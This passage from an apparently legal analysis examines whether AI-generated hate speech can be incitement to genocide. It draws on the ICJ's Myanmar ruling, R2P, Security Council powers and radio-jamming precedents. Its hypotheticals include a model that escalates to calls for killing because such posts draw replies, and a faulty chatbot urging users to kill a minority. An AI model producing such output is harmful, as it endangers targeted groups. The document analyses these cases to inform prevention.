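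The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers this standard practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Since Myanmar had not announced a plan to destroy the Rohingya, the judges had to infer intent from its conduct, and they could do so only if no other inference was reasonable. The six dissenters had no doubt that the army had committed serious violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for its conduct. Milanovic's earlier post, EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), describes the majority as more flexible about evidence than the Court had been in its cases on Bosnia and Croatia.

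That flexibility helped make the propaganda relevant. In Croatia's case against Serbia, the Court declined in 2015 to discuss the political and historical origins of the violence. Theilen (2026), in *Kontext Als Absicht*, points out that the Court now considers what it calls the general context. The table of contents of the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2026) lists anti-Rohingya hate speech under that heading, alongside discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and forcible displacement.

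The online part of the campaign included a coordinated network of 43 Facebook pages that the military ran or had links to, according to *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026). The page of the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers. Between July and December 2017, 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 items of hate speech, which called the Rohingya animals and presented them as a threat to the survival of Buddhism. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the Court's conclusion that the state's conduct had "portrayed the Rohingya both as subhuman and as a violent threat". The Court counted this as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent.

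The Gambia also argued that the posts were direct and public incitement, and the judges rejected this by fourteen votes to one. They accepted that the posts encouraged violence and hatred, but were not satisfied that whoever made them had the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya, or that the posts "constituted a direct appeal for the commission of genocide", as Solomon reports. The vote means that at least eight of the nine judges who found that Myanmar had committed genocide also found that it had not incited genocide.

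These findings are compatible because they answer different questions. The Court inferred the state's intent from a pattern that deHahn sets out, which included hate speech, discrimination, the burning of Rohingya villages while neighbouring ones stood untouched, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the scale and organisation of the operations. A post that calls people animals fits a plan to destroy them, but on its own it also fits a plan to frighten them into leaving or to win public support for the army. Such a post can therefore be evidence of the state's intent without proving the intent of the person who posted it. Even proof of that person's intent would not have made up for the lack of an appeal to commit genocide.

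The ruling is also somewhat narrower than the vote suggests. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* says the rejected claim concerned inciting private persons, which seems to leave open how the Court would treat an appeal to soldiers. The judges could not rule on Facebook's own conduct, because only states can be parties before the ICJ.

### What the threshold means for an intervening state

If a campaign of more than 10,000 hateful posts, run by a military while it was committing genocide, does not qualify as incitement to genocide, few AI services will produce output that does. In most cases the evidence will be weaker. Investigators could connect the Myanmar pages to the army, but the people behind a network of automated accounts may be unknown, and a chatbot's provider may have no hostility toward the minority. A government that justified action in September 2017 by accusing the pages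 of inciting genocide would have relied on a claim that the Court rejected nine years later.

Outsiders may still have been justified in acting against the network. The Court was deciding whether a state had breached a treaty, long after the event and on a standard of proof close to that of a criminal trial. Someone deciding whether to warn a provider, or to ask it to geo-block a service, does not need that degree of certainty. Facebook did not need a finding of incitement to remove military accounts in 2018. The Court itself applied a lower standard earlier in the same case, when it ordered Myanmar in January 2020 to ensure that its military did not commit genocide or directly and publicly incite it. The Gambia had to show only that the rights it claimed were plausible and that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm.

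That order bound Myanmar, a party to the case, and did not permit outside states to act on Myanmar's territory. But it suggests how a careful acting state should frame its case. Incitement to genocide is a strong ground when the output openly calls for killing members of a group. When the output falls short of that, the state should present the propaganda as one of several signs that atrocity crimes are coming, as the Court did. If the state overclaims, a provider or host state that doubts the accusation of genocide has an easy reason to dismiss the warning about violence too.

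### Who holds the intent when a model writes the words?

All the speakers in these cases were people. When a model composes the text, the person with genocidal intent might be the user who requested it, the operator who set up the application or the developer who trained the model. It is also possible that nobody had that intent.

The simplest case is a user who asks a model for a call to kill a minority and then publishes it. He is in the same position as someone who hires a speechwriter, because he chose to publish the words even though he didn't write them. His intent may be easier to prove than that of radio presenters, since a hosted service usually keeps a record of his requests. He could say that the model added the call to kill and that he posted the text without reading it. That is hard to believe about a single post, but it may be true if he let an agent publish hundreds of messages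 overnight.

Operators are a harder case because they give general instructions and do not see each output. An operator who tells an agent to persuade people to exterminate a group has the necessary intent, even if he never reads what it writes. But if he tells it to make people afraid of the group, and the model starts calling for killing because those posts attract more replies, he is reckless about murder but does not intend it. Recklessness is not enough for genocide, so a propagandist could protect himself by keeping his instructions vague and letting the model escalate.

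Nahimana's own conviction offers a possible way round this. The appeals judges upheld it because he was a superior who had failed to stop the station's journalists from inciting genocide, not because of anything he had broadcast himself. Part of the evidence that he could have stopped them was that RTLM's attacks on the UN peacekeeping force ended when he intervened. A provider has far tighter control of its model than Nahimana had of his presenters. But superior responsibility requires subordinates who have committed a crime, and the ICC can try only natural persons. The doctrine could therefore apply to an executive whose staff knowingly run a service that incites genocide, but not to one whose model has malfunctioned, because software is not legally a subordinate.

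A developer who releases a general-purpose model foresees that somebody will probably misuse it, but that falls well short of wanting a particular group destroyed. Only a developer who adapts a model for a movement he knows is planning a genocide comes close, and he would more naturally count as an accomplice.

If a faulty update made a chatbot urge its users to kill their neighbours, and nobody at the company wanted that, it would not be incitement to genocide, however many people read the messages. Some researchers argue that advanced models have goals of their own, but even if they are right, no international court could put a model on trial. Once somebody warns the provider, leaving the service running becomes much harder to excuse, but the staff's knowledge of what it is doing still does not amount to an intent to destroy the targeted group.

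### Complicity and the companies

Complicity covers people who help with a crime without being its main perpetrator. Hakim's *How Social Media Companies Could Be Complicit in Incitement to Genocide* argues that it can apply to the staff of social media companies. The paper's premise is that incitement to genocide is a crime in itself. This is open to dispute under the Rome Statute, which lists incitement among the ways a person can be responsible for crimes. If incitement were only a way of taking part in a genocide, a platform's employees could hardly be complicit in it before a genocide took place.

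Hakim then considers what employees must have intended or known to be liable. The Rome Statute ordinarily requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which few engineers or managers do. But where a group commits the crime together, a person can be liable under Article 25(3)(d) for intentionally contributing while knowing what the group intends. He applies this to a coordinated social media campaign and concludes that individual employees could be liable, though companies generally could not.

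The theory also applies to an AI provider's staff if they learn that a militia's propaganda unit is using their model to write calls for genocide and they keep the account open. The case against them is stronger in one respect than the case against a social network's staff, because their product composes the message as well as carrying it. Their best defence is that they gave the militia the same service as everyone else. The United States Supreme Court accepted a version of that defence in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), holding that platforms had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group's supporters use their services and by recommending its content as they did any other. That was a civil claim under an American statute and does not bind an international court, but it shows that judges may be reluctant to treat ordinary service as assistance.

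A provider's staff can be complicit in incitement to genocide only if someone else committed it, and that crime requires genocidal intent. Complicity can therefore apply when someone deliberately misuses a model, but not when the model malfunctions and nobody intended genocide.

Companies themselves can face prosecution in some national courts. In 2021 France's highest criminal court allowed investigators to pursue the cement company Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity. Lafarge's Syrian subsidiary had paid armed groups, including Islamic State, so that it could keep a factory running. The court held that an accomplice must know that the principal is committing or about to commit the crimes, but need not share the principal's aim. An AI provider based in France or with assets there might face a similar case, but paying an armed group millions of euros is much more obviously help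 than failing to close an account.

The ICC Prosecutor's 2025 policy on cyber-enabled crimes commits the office to investigating Rome Statute crimes carried out or assisted by digital means. It is useful mainly because it commits investigators to seeking evidence such as server logs and account records. The policy creates no new crime, cannot relax the requirement of intent and does not give the Court jurisdiction over companies. The Court also needs a link to a member state or a referral from the Security Council, and neither the United States nor China is a member. In 2024, the Prosecutor applied for a warrant against Myanmar's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, for deportation and persecution. The Court had jurisdiction over those crimes because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, which is a member.

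Solomon argues that legal frameworks must evolve to deal with how digital technology can facilitate mass atrocities. One possible reform would extend criminal liability for incitement to people who are reckless. This would cover the operator with the vague instructions, but it would also expose almost every developer of a general-purpose model to prosecution, since they all know that misuse is likely. It would also give governments a serious criminal charge to use against journalists and campaigners whose words somebody later acted on. A regulatory duty on providers to investigate credible warnings and correct dangerous outputs would address the malfunction directly, without requiring proof of intent, but it would have limited reach over providers abroad.

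### Three examples

Suppose a user clones a militia commander's voice and posts a recording on a public channel, in a region where the militia has begun killing members of a minority. The recording tells listeners to kill everyone in the group and names the villages where they live. Because the call is direct and public, the user has committed incitement to genocide if he wanted the group destroyed, even if nobody obeys. The fact that the commander never spoke the words is no defence. The user's intent could be in doubt, because somebody might fake such an order to discredit the militia. That person would not be guilty of incitement to genocide, but the recording would be just as dangerous and the case for removing it just as strong.

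In a second case, an update to a popular chatbot is followed by private conversations in which it tells users that a local minority deserves to die and that they should help. Nobody at the company intended this. The output is direct enough, but it is probably not public and nobody has the necessary intent, so it is not incitement to genocide. There is also no human advocate of hatred for the state to punish under Article 20(2). The affected state may still order the provider to correct the model or suspend it locally, if its law gives it that power and the order goes no further than necessary.

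The hardest of the three is a network of automated accounts that spreads invented reports of atrocities by a minority, compares its members to vermin and urges people to drive them out of a border district. An unknown group runs the network with a model hosted abroad. The case closely resembles the Myanmar pages. After the ICJ's ruling, a claim of incitement to genocide would probably fail, because the posts call for expulsion and the group's intent is unknown. If residents act on the posts, the people behind the network may be guilty of instigating deportation or of persecution. Until then, the posts are best described as advocacy of hatred that incites violence, which the host state has a duty to prohibit if it has accepted Article 20(2) in full. The posts are also evidence of a growing risk of atrocity crimes, and an outside government can present them as such without proving the group's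 intent.

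## Do the Responsibility to Protect and the duty to prevent genocide authorise action?

A government that wants to act against an AI service abroad before anyone has been killed will probably cite the Responsibility to Protect or the duty to prevent genocide. Only the duty to prevent is law, and it covers only genocide, whereas the Responsibility to Protect covers all the atrocity crimes. Both give a state reasons to use the powers it already has, but neither lets it do what international law otherwise forbids. Any additional power has to come from the UN Charter or, in Africa, from the African Union's founding treaty.

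### What UN members agreed in 2005

The Responsibility to Protect (R2P) grew out of outsiders' failure to stop the genocides in Rwanda and at Srebrenica, and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation. In 2001 an international commission sponsored by Canada proposed that a state's sovereignty carries a responsibility to protect its own people. It also suggested alternatives for when the Council was deadlocked, including action by regional organisations that would seek the Council's approval afterwards.

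World leaders adopted a narrower version of the Responsibility to Protect in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the 2005 World Summit Outcome. In paragraph 138, each state accepts a responsibility to protect "its populations" from atrocity crimes, which entails preventing the crimes, "including their incitement". Incitement appears nowhere else in the two paragraphs, so each state commits only to protecting its own population from it. Other states should encourage and help each state to meet that commitment.

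Paragraph 139 covers action by outsiders. The UN should first use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. Members also declare themselves "prepared to take collective action" if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "are manifestly failing" to protect their populations. This declaration covers only action taken through the Security Council and in accordance with the Charter, and the paragraph omits the commission's alternatives to the Council. Members would also decide "case-by-case", so they did not promise to act every time.

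This scheme fits a foreign AI service awkwardly. In the earlier example, a chatbot from state A, on servers in state B, urges users in state C to drive out a minority. A and B are not failing their own populations, so R2P hardly applies to them. C's government may be doing everything it can, and it would be odd to accuse it of manifest failure because a foreign company ignores its requests. The leaders who endorsed R2P in 2005 had in mind governments that attack or abandon their own people. The case would be much closer to that if C's government were running the chatbot itself.

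Collective action need not wait for a massacre, because a government can fail to protect people before anyone attacks them, for instance by letting militias arm and broadcasters call for murder. But the condition in paragraph 139 refers to the crimes, not to incitement, so an AI system's hateful output alone would be a weak basis for invoking it.

### The three pillars and the effect of Libya

In 2009 Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, divided the Responsibility to Protect into three pillars. Pillar one is each state's responsibility for its own population, pillar two is international help in meeting that responsibility, and pillar three is a timely and decisive collective response when a state manifestly fails to meet it. Pillar two suits an affected state that wants to protect people but has no authority over the provider. That state can ask the provider's host state to pass on a warning,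 to compel the provider to preserve evidence or to have the service geo-blocked. The host state can do these things under its own law, without anyone overriding its sovereignty.

None of the pillars creates a legal power. The Summit Outcome is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. In the United Nations' *Responsibility to protect* (2024), Guterres calls R2P a political commitment "based on applicable legal obligations", including those in the Genocide Convention. Those obligations would exist without R2P. During the negotiations, the US ambassador, John Bolton, wrote to other delegations that his government did not accept any legal obligation to intervene. Paragraph 139 gave the Council no power that it had not held since 1945. R2P is useful in argument, because a government that opposes action has to explain why its 2005 commitment does not apply.

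The 2011 intervention in Libya made that argument harder to win. In February Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters. Eleven days after the protests began, the Council unanimously froze the assets of Gaddafi and his family, imposed an arms embargo and referred the situation to the ICC. On 17 March, with five members abstaining, it authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown the government and killed Gaddafi in October. Russia and China complained that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians to pursue regime change. A British parliamentary committee reached a similar view in 2016.

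The distrust soon extended to measures far milder than bombing. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria that went no further than expressing an intention to consider options, including non-forcible measures under Article 41 of the Charter. Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria apart from the Libyan experience. Even a modest proposal to cut off a chatbot could meet the same suspicion if members saw it as the first step towards something larger.

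Brazil, which had abstained in the Libya vote, responded with the idea of "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would closely monitor how states used its mandates. A resolution on an AI service could easily adopt that idea by naming the service and the territory, ruling out force, requiring monthly reports and expiring after 90 days unless the Council renewed it.

### What the UN has said about technology and R2P

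Writers on R2P have treated digital technology mainly as a problem of implementation. D'Alessandra and Gildea (2024), in *Technology, R2P, and the UN framework of analysis for atrocity crimes*, ask how digital and cyber technology should affect how R2P is understood, and how analysts could account for it in tools such as the Framework of Analysis. Better answers would help a government recognise danger sooner, but would not change who may act on the warning.

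In his 2024 report, Guterres observed that social media and messaging services had enabled the exponential spread of content that may incite violence. Where data existed, about 70 per cent of the people targeted by online hate belonged to minorities. His concerns about AI itself were facial recognition, biometric data and biased predictions that governments might use against particular groups. For emerging risks, he suggested measures that included messages of tolerance, answers to disinformation and mediation. He also counted routine internet shutdowns among the conditions that make a society more susceptible to atrocity crimes. A government that invokes R2P to cut off a service therefore has to show that it is not creating one of these conditions.

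The UN human rights office (OHCHR) recorded a similar discussion, held in December 2023, in *Intersessional meeting to mark the seventy-fifth anniversary of the Convention* (2025). Delegates agreed that each state was responsible for safeguarding its own population from genocide, and most of those who spoke wanted better international cooperation on moderating online speech. Peggy Hicks, a senior OHCHR official, told them that states had the primary responsibility for putting effective guardrails on social media companies. She warned that hasty or poor regulation could suppress dissent, and she wanted companies to consider options between removing content and leaving it up, such as adding warning labels or showing it to fewer people. Her advice is more useful to a host state that is willing to regulate its own companies than to a third state facing a host that is unwilling.

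### The Security Council's power to interrupt communications

The Security Council can overrule an unwilling host state. It must first determine, under Article 39 of the Charter, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, including "complete or partial interruption" of economic relations and of postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication". Article 25 requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 this obligation prevails over their obligations under other treaties.

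The internet is a "means of communication" under Article 41 of the UN Charter, and suspending one chatbot in one country would be a "partial interruption". The Security Council could act even against a service that these words did not cover. In 1995, the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Tadić case that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. They also accepted that a conflict inside a single country can be a threat to the peace. The Council has already acted against incitement under Chapter VII of the Charter, notably in 2004, when it demanded that the authorities in Côte d'Ivoire stop broadcasts inciting hatred.

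A Council resolution could order the provider's home state to make the company block users in the affected state. It could forbid companies everywhere to supply a named service with computing, payments or an app-store listing, which would also affect a provider that had moved its servers. It could freeze the assets of people who run a network of automated accounts, or require download sites to delist an open-weight model.

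Such orders bind governments, not companies, and each government has to implement them in its own law. In the United States, the UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the president restrict economic relations and communications to carry out an Article 41 decision, but any restriction on speech would still have to satisfy the American constitution. European courts may also interfere. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the EU's highest court annulled an asset freeze that implemented a Security Council listing, because the man listed had no fair chance to contest the allegations. A resolution that let the provider see and answer the evidence would be less vulnerable in court.

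### The veto

Such a resolution would be hard to adopt. It needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against it from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on compulsory measures under Chapter VII. A permanent member could therefore veto an order directed at a company on its own territory, and the United States and China are the leading AI host states.

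A permanent member may also protect a government it has other reasons to support. The Council can enforce the ICJ's judgment against Myanmar, but in the Council on Foreign Relations' *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya* (2026), David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, considers this unlikely because of the American, Chinese and Russian vetoes. The United States has reportedly moved towards engaging with Myanmar's military government, although the State Department found in 2022 that the military had committed genocide. If the Council will not enforce a judgment about a completed genocide, it is unlikely to act on a warning of a future one based partly on chatbot logs.

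A permanent member that wants to act against companies on its own territory has little need for the Council because it can use its own law, and one that doesn't want to act can veto the resolution. Article 41 is therefore most useful when the host state has no veto and no permanent member would use one to protect it. For example, a militia's propaganda network might rent servers in a small state that ignores every request to act. Article 41 would also help a host government that wanted to act but needed an international obligation to justify doing so at home.

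UN members have tried to discourage vetoes. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met after every veto to debate it. More than 120 states, including France and the United Kingdom, support a code of conduct under which they would not vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end atrocity crimes. The United States, China and Russia do not. The Assembly can also recommend collective measures when the Council is deadlocked, under the 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure. Governments could cite such a recommendation when restricting a service at home, but it would not oblige the host state to cooperate or legalise an otherwise unlawful operation against servers there.

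### The African Union's right to intervene

Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union the right "to intervene in a Member State" in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state and government decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, so no member has a veto. Each state consented to this power when it joined, which gives it a much firmer legal basis than R2P.

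The African Union has never used its power to intervene in a member state under Article 4(h). It came closest in December 2015, after a political crisis in Burundi turned violent. Its Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 and proposed that the Assembly invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused to accept the troops. The government refused, and in January 2016 the heads of state decided not to send the troops without its consent.

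For AI services, the main limit is the phrase "in a Member State". The Union could act in an affected African state or, if the conditions were met there, in an African host state, but its members cannot consent on behalf of the United States or China. It could ask an American company to suspend a service and coordinate blocking by African governments, but the model would keep running. Article 23 of the Act also allows sanctions, such as denying "transport and communications links", against members that defy the Union's decisions. This might persuade a government that was sheltering a propaganda network to change course, but if used broadly it would also isolate the people at risk.

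Two legal questions remain open. Article 4(h) refers to the crimes themselves and not to a risk of them, so a government could object that the Union had acted too early. Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional bodies to take "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorisation. This is a serious obstacle to sending troops without the government's present consent, although some lawyers think its advance consent is enough. Ordering members to block a service would probably raise no such problem, because regional bodies regularly impose sanctions without asking the Council.

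### The duty to prevent genocide

The duty to prevent genocide is binding and does not depend on a UN vote. In Article I of the Genocide Convention, more than 150 states undertake to prevent and punish genocide. The Convention contains little detail about how they should prevent it. The ICJ gave its fullest explanation of the duty in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Serbia's government had long financed and supplied those forces. *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* (Gattini, 2007) records that the ICJ held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duties to prevent and punish genocide. The court did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide or been complicit in it.

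Under paragraph 430 of the judgment, a state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide, but it does not have to succeed. It is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have contributed to preventing the genocide. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. That capacity depends on distance, on political and other links with those people, and on the state's legal position, because "every State may only act within the limits permitted by international law". Serbia had unmatched influence over the Bosnian Serbs, and the Court saw no evidence that Serbia had used any of it.

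A state cannot excuse itself by showing that its efforts would have failed anyway. The judges reasoned that several states together might have achieved what one could not. Under paragraph 431, the duty to act begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

In the same paragraph, however, the Court held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place. This is hard to reconcile with a duty about conduct, because two governments could ignore the same warning in the same way, and only the one whose neighbour went on to commit genocide would have broken the law. The Court now seems to have changed its position. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, writes that the Court recognises that a state may breach the obligation when there is a serious risk of genocide. If later cases confirm this, a state could challenge a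 host government's inaction while there was still time to stop the killing.

The 2007 judgment has other weaknesses as a guide for governments. Forlati notes in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that courts usually work out the content of such duties case by case, but the ICJ did not do so and held states responsible only for manifest breaches. Bosnia also received only a declaration that Serbia had broken the law, with no compensation for the failure to prevent genocide. The Court could have awarded compensation only if it had been sufficiently certain that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia complied. A state that failed to restrain an AI provider would be even less likely to pay, since incitement is usually one cause among many.

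### What the Myanmar ruling adds on prevention

In its 2026 judgment in The Gambia's case against Myanmar, the International Court of Justice rejected the claim of incitement but upheld, by nine votes to six, the separate claim that Myanmar had breached its duty to prevent genocide. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the court ruled this way because Myanmar did nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks alongside its forces. A state that commits genocide through its own soldiers can therefore also be responsible for failing to restrain civilians who take part.

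The facts were easier than those of an AI case. The civilians were on Myanmar's territory, acting alongside its soldiers, and the army was clearly able to stop them. The finding supports holding a state responsible for private conduct under its control, but it does not settle how much influence a government has over killers in another country by regulating the company whose chatbot they use.

The case also confirmed The Gambia's right to sue. IIMM's *ICJ*, a summary by the UN's investigators for Myanmar, reports that the Court based this right on the "common interest" of all parties to the Convention in preventing and punishing genocide. A third state that has suffered no harm can therefore sue a host state over the duty to prevent, provided the Court has jurisdiction over both. The investigators had also given both sides a report on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. A similar report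 about an AI service, sent to the host state during a crisis, would make it very hard for that government to claim later that it did not know of the risk.

### What the duty asks of a host state

The Court's 2007 language on preventing genocide concerns a state's influence over people likely to commit it, but also covers links "of all other kinds" and any measure within the state's power that might have contributed to prevention. Taking away a tool that the perpetrators use fits that description, whether the tool is a rifle or a service that clones their commander's voice. This applies even to a host state that has never armed or paid the militia in state C and regulates only a software company whose staff the militia has never met, though such a state might argue that it has no influence over the killers.

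Arms exports offer the nearest parallel. In 2024 Nicaragua accused Germany before the ICJ of failing to prevent genocide in Gaza, among other things by supplying weapons to Israel. The Court declined to order an immediate halt, citing Germany's procedure for assessing the risks of each export and a steep fall in the value of the licences it had granted since late 2023. But the Court also refused to dismiss the case at that stage and reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict. A state hosting an AI system would be in a similarly strong position if it could show that it had and used a procedure for examining warnings.

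The 2007 test does not require a measure to prevent most of a genocide. Silencing RTLM would probably have prevented only a small part of the Rwandan genocide, but that is enough. By the same reasoning, a host state cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the militia also has a radio station.

Once a credible warning of genocide arrives, the host state should find out which company runs the service and who is using it, have the company preserve its logs, and assess the risk in the affected state. If the warning holds up, the host state should use its legal powers to have the dangerous accounts closed or the output corrected. If that fails, it should suspend the service in the affected state. It should choose the narrowest measure likely to work, because international law, including human rights law, limits what it may do. If it lacks the legal powers it needs, it should seek them. Because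 only a manifest failure is a breach, a government should be safe from liability if it investigates promptly and makes a reasonable choice that turns out to be wrong, but not if it receives the warning and does nothing.

In the example of the company from state A with servers in state B, both states have the duty, and neither can rely on the other to act. A has more ways to change the model, while B can have the servers switched off. If the company has published the weights, A's influence falls sharply, but B can still act against the machines on its territory.

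The United States, the most important host state, has limited its obligations under the Genocide Convention. When it ratified the treaty in 1988, it attached a reservation that nothing in the Convention requires or authorises action that the US constitution prohibits. Several European governments objected that a state cannot use its domestic law to escape a treaty, but American courts would probably still apply the constitution first. Financial sanctions against a named militia would probably withstand a constitutional challenge more easily than an order controlling what a company's chatbot may say.

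### What the duty gives a third state

The duty also applies to states that host no part of the AI system. A state has considerable influence, and must use it, if the provider wants to keep its large market or if it has close ties to the affected state's army. A small, distant state may be able to do little more than pass on a warning and vote for action at the UN, and the duty requires no more of it.

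Under the 2007 judgment, a state's duty to prevent genocide does not authorise it to take measures that would otherwise be unlawful, which may include disabling a foreign server. The Court assesses a state's capacity to prevent genocide partly by what the state may lawfully do. A state that cannot lawfully break into the server is therefore not treated as having the means to do so, and does not breach the duty by leaving the server alone. In 2022, after Russia had cited an alleged genocide to justify invading Ukraine, the Court also doubted that the Convention authorises a state to use force unilaterally in another's territory to prevent genocide.

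This reading is morally troubling because it could legally bar a government from switching off a service that it can see directing killers to their victims, even when it has the means to do so and the host state refuses to respond. But any state can allege a serious risk of genocide, and if the allegation alone permitted otherwise unlawful measures, the government making it could decide the extent of its own powers. Another rule, such as the law on countermeasures, might excuse an operation of this kind, but only if that rule's own conditions are met.

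The lawful options are still substantial. A third state can:

- warn the provider and the host state, with evidence, which also starts the clock on what the host state knows;
- restrict the service and the provider's business on its own territory, as far as its other obligations allow;
- call on UN bodies to act, as Article VIII of the Genocide Convention expressly permits;
- sue the host state at the ICJ and ask for provisional measures while the case is pending.

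Suing a host state under the Genocide Convention is a weaker option than The Gambia's success suggests. The United States and China both made reservations to Article IX, which gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes under the Convention, so neither can be sued under it without consent. The United Arab Emirates, a growing centre for AI computing, made a similar reservation. When Sudan accused the Emirates of complicity in genocide in Darfur by supporting a militia, the Court removed the case from its list in May 2025 because it manifestly lacked jurisdiction. Even a host state that has accepted Article IX could object that the judges would have to rule on the conduct of the affected state, which is not a party to the case. The Court generally declines to do that, under a principle dating from a 1954 case about Albanian gold.

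### Risks of other atrocity crimes

All of this depends on a serious risk of genocide, and calls for expulsion may not show one. The six dissenters in Myanmar's case were still unsure of the difference between expulsion and genocide after seven years of proceedings. A host state that had been warned could say in good faith that it foresaw ethnic cleansing but not genocide. This defence may succeed when the signs are mixed, but it should fail when they are strong, because the test is whether there was a serious risk, not whether genocide was the only explanation.

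For war crimes, the Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure respect" for their rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this to include using influence over warring parties abroad, a reading the United States disputes. No general treaty yet obliges states to prevent crimes against humanity. UN members agreed in December 2024 to negotiate one, at conferences planned for 2028 and 2029. Their starting draft would require each state to take preventive measures "in any territory under its jurisdiction" and cooperate with others. Servers and companies in a host state would be on such territory, and the negotiators could say explicitly that the obligation covers services operating from there even when the victims are elsewhere.

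## What did action against radio and television establish?

Governments have already had to decide what to do about foreign broadcasters that incite violence. Between 1994 and 2004, outsiders left a broadcaster in Rwanda alone, took over another's transmitters in Bosnia, bombed one in Serbia and threatened sanctions against the people behind one in Côte d'Ivoire. The legal grounds also varied.

### Rwanda, 1994

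Jamming a radio station means transmitting on its frequency so that listeners cannot make out the programme. During the Rwandan genocide, human rights groups and members of Congress urged the Clinton administration to jam RTLM, according to a collection of declassified American documents edited by Ferroggiaro (2001). On 5 May 1994 Frank Wisner, the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, advised the White House against it. He thought jamming would be ineffective and expensive, and that helping the relief effort would be wiser. *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda*, in The Independent, reports that his reasons included Rwanda's mountains and the danger to a slow, propeller-driven aircraft.

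Senator Edward Kennedy tried again on 1 June, asking the administration in the US Senate's *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (1994) to jam the broadcasts together with its UN allies. The Pentagon's policy office objected in a memorandum of 9 June, included in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994). It argued that no ground station outside Rwanda could jam the broadcasts, and that the only suitable aircraft, the Air National Guard's Commando Solo, cost about $8,500 an hour, could barely defend itself, and would have to jam around the clock until the massacres ended.

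The memorandum also raised legal objections. Lawyers at the State Department and the Pentagon thought jamming by the United States alone would violate international agreements on radio transmission. Jamming under UN auspices would probably require a mandate under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which did not exist. Either way, people would question the neutrality of whoever did the jamming.

Cost was a poor reason to refuse jamming. At $8,500 an hour, a hundred days of continuous jamming would have cost about $20 million, close to the $19 million that the State Department was passing to the UN in July for the refugee crisis that followed. A Chapter VII mandate was also obtainable. The Security Council gave one to a French-led force on 22 June, once France wanted to intervene, but its purpose was to protect civilians and nobody tested whether it covered jamming.

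The practical objections were stronger. The State Department had itself asked the Pentagon for preliminary plans to jam mobile transmitters as well as fixed ones. Most of the killing had also happened before Wisner replied, so jamming from that day could have prevented only part of the harm that researchers later attributed to RTLM.

American officials considered a different approach a year later, in July 1995, when Hutu extremists were broadcasting against Tutsi from a similar station near the border between Burundi and Zaire. The Pentagon's special operations office suggested helping Burundi, the state under threat, to do its own jamming if the two countries' forces could not find and destroy the transmitter. The United States would help Burundi's government buy the equipment and train people to use it.

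### Bosnia, 1997

Outsiders went much further in Bosnia, where they already had soldiers. The 1995 Dayton peace agreement had ended the war and left Bosnia as one state with two parts, one of them the Serb-run Republika Srpska. NATO led a Stabilisation Force (SFOR), and a civilian High Representative, by then the Spanish diplomat Carlos Westendorp, oversaw the political settlement. Allies of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader whom the UN tribunal had charged with genocide, controlled Serb Radio and Television (SRT), which broadcast from the town of Pale. During the war, SRT had regularly carried false reports of Muslims and Croats slaughtering Serbs, according to *Information Intervention* (Price, 2000).

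The Dayton agreement did not expressly allow anyone to close a station. The governments supervising the settlement added such a power when they met in Sintra, Portugal, in May 1997. The Peace Implementation Council's *PIC Sintra Declaration* (1997) allowed the High Representative to suspend any media whose output was in "persistent and blatant contravention" of the letter or spirit of the peace agreement, and Bosnia's leaders did not have to sign it. NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (1997), issued on 30 August, authorised SFOR to help enforce such suspensions.

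American troops took one SRT transmitter, at Udrigovo, that August. A crowd of more than 250 attacked them there on 1 September. The next day the troops returned the transmitter in exchange for promises that SRT would stop inflammatory reporting about SFOR and give an hour of prime time each day to other political views.

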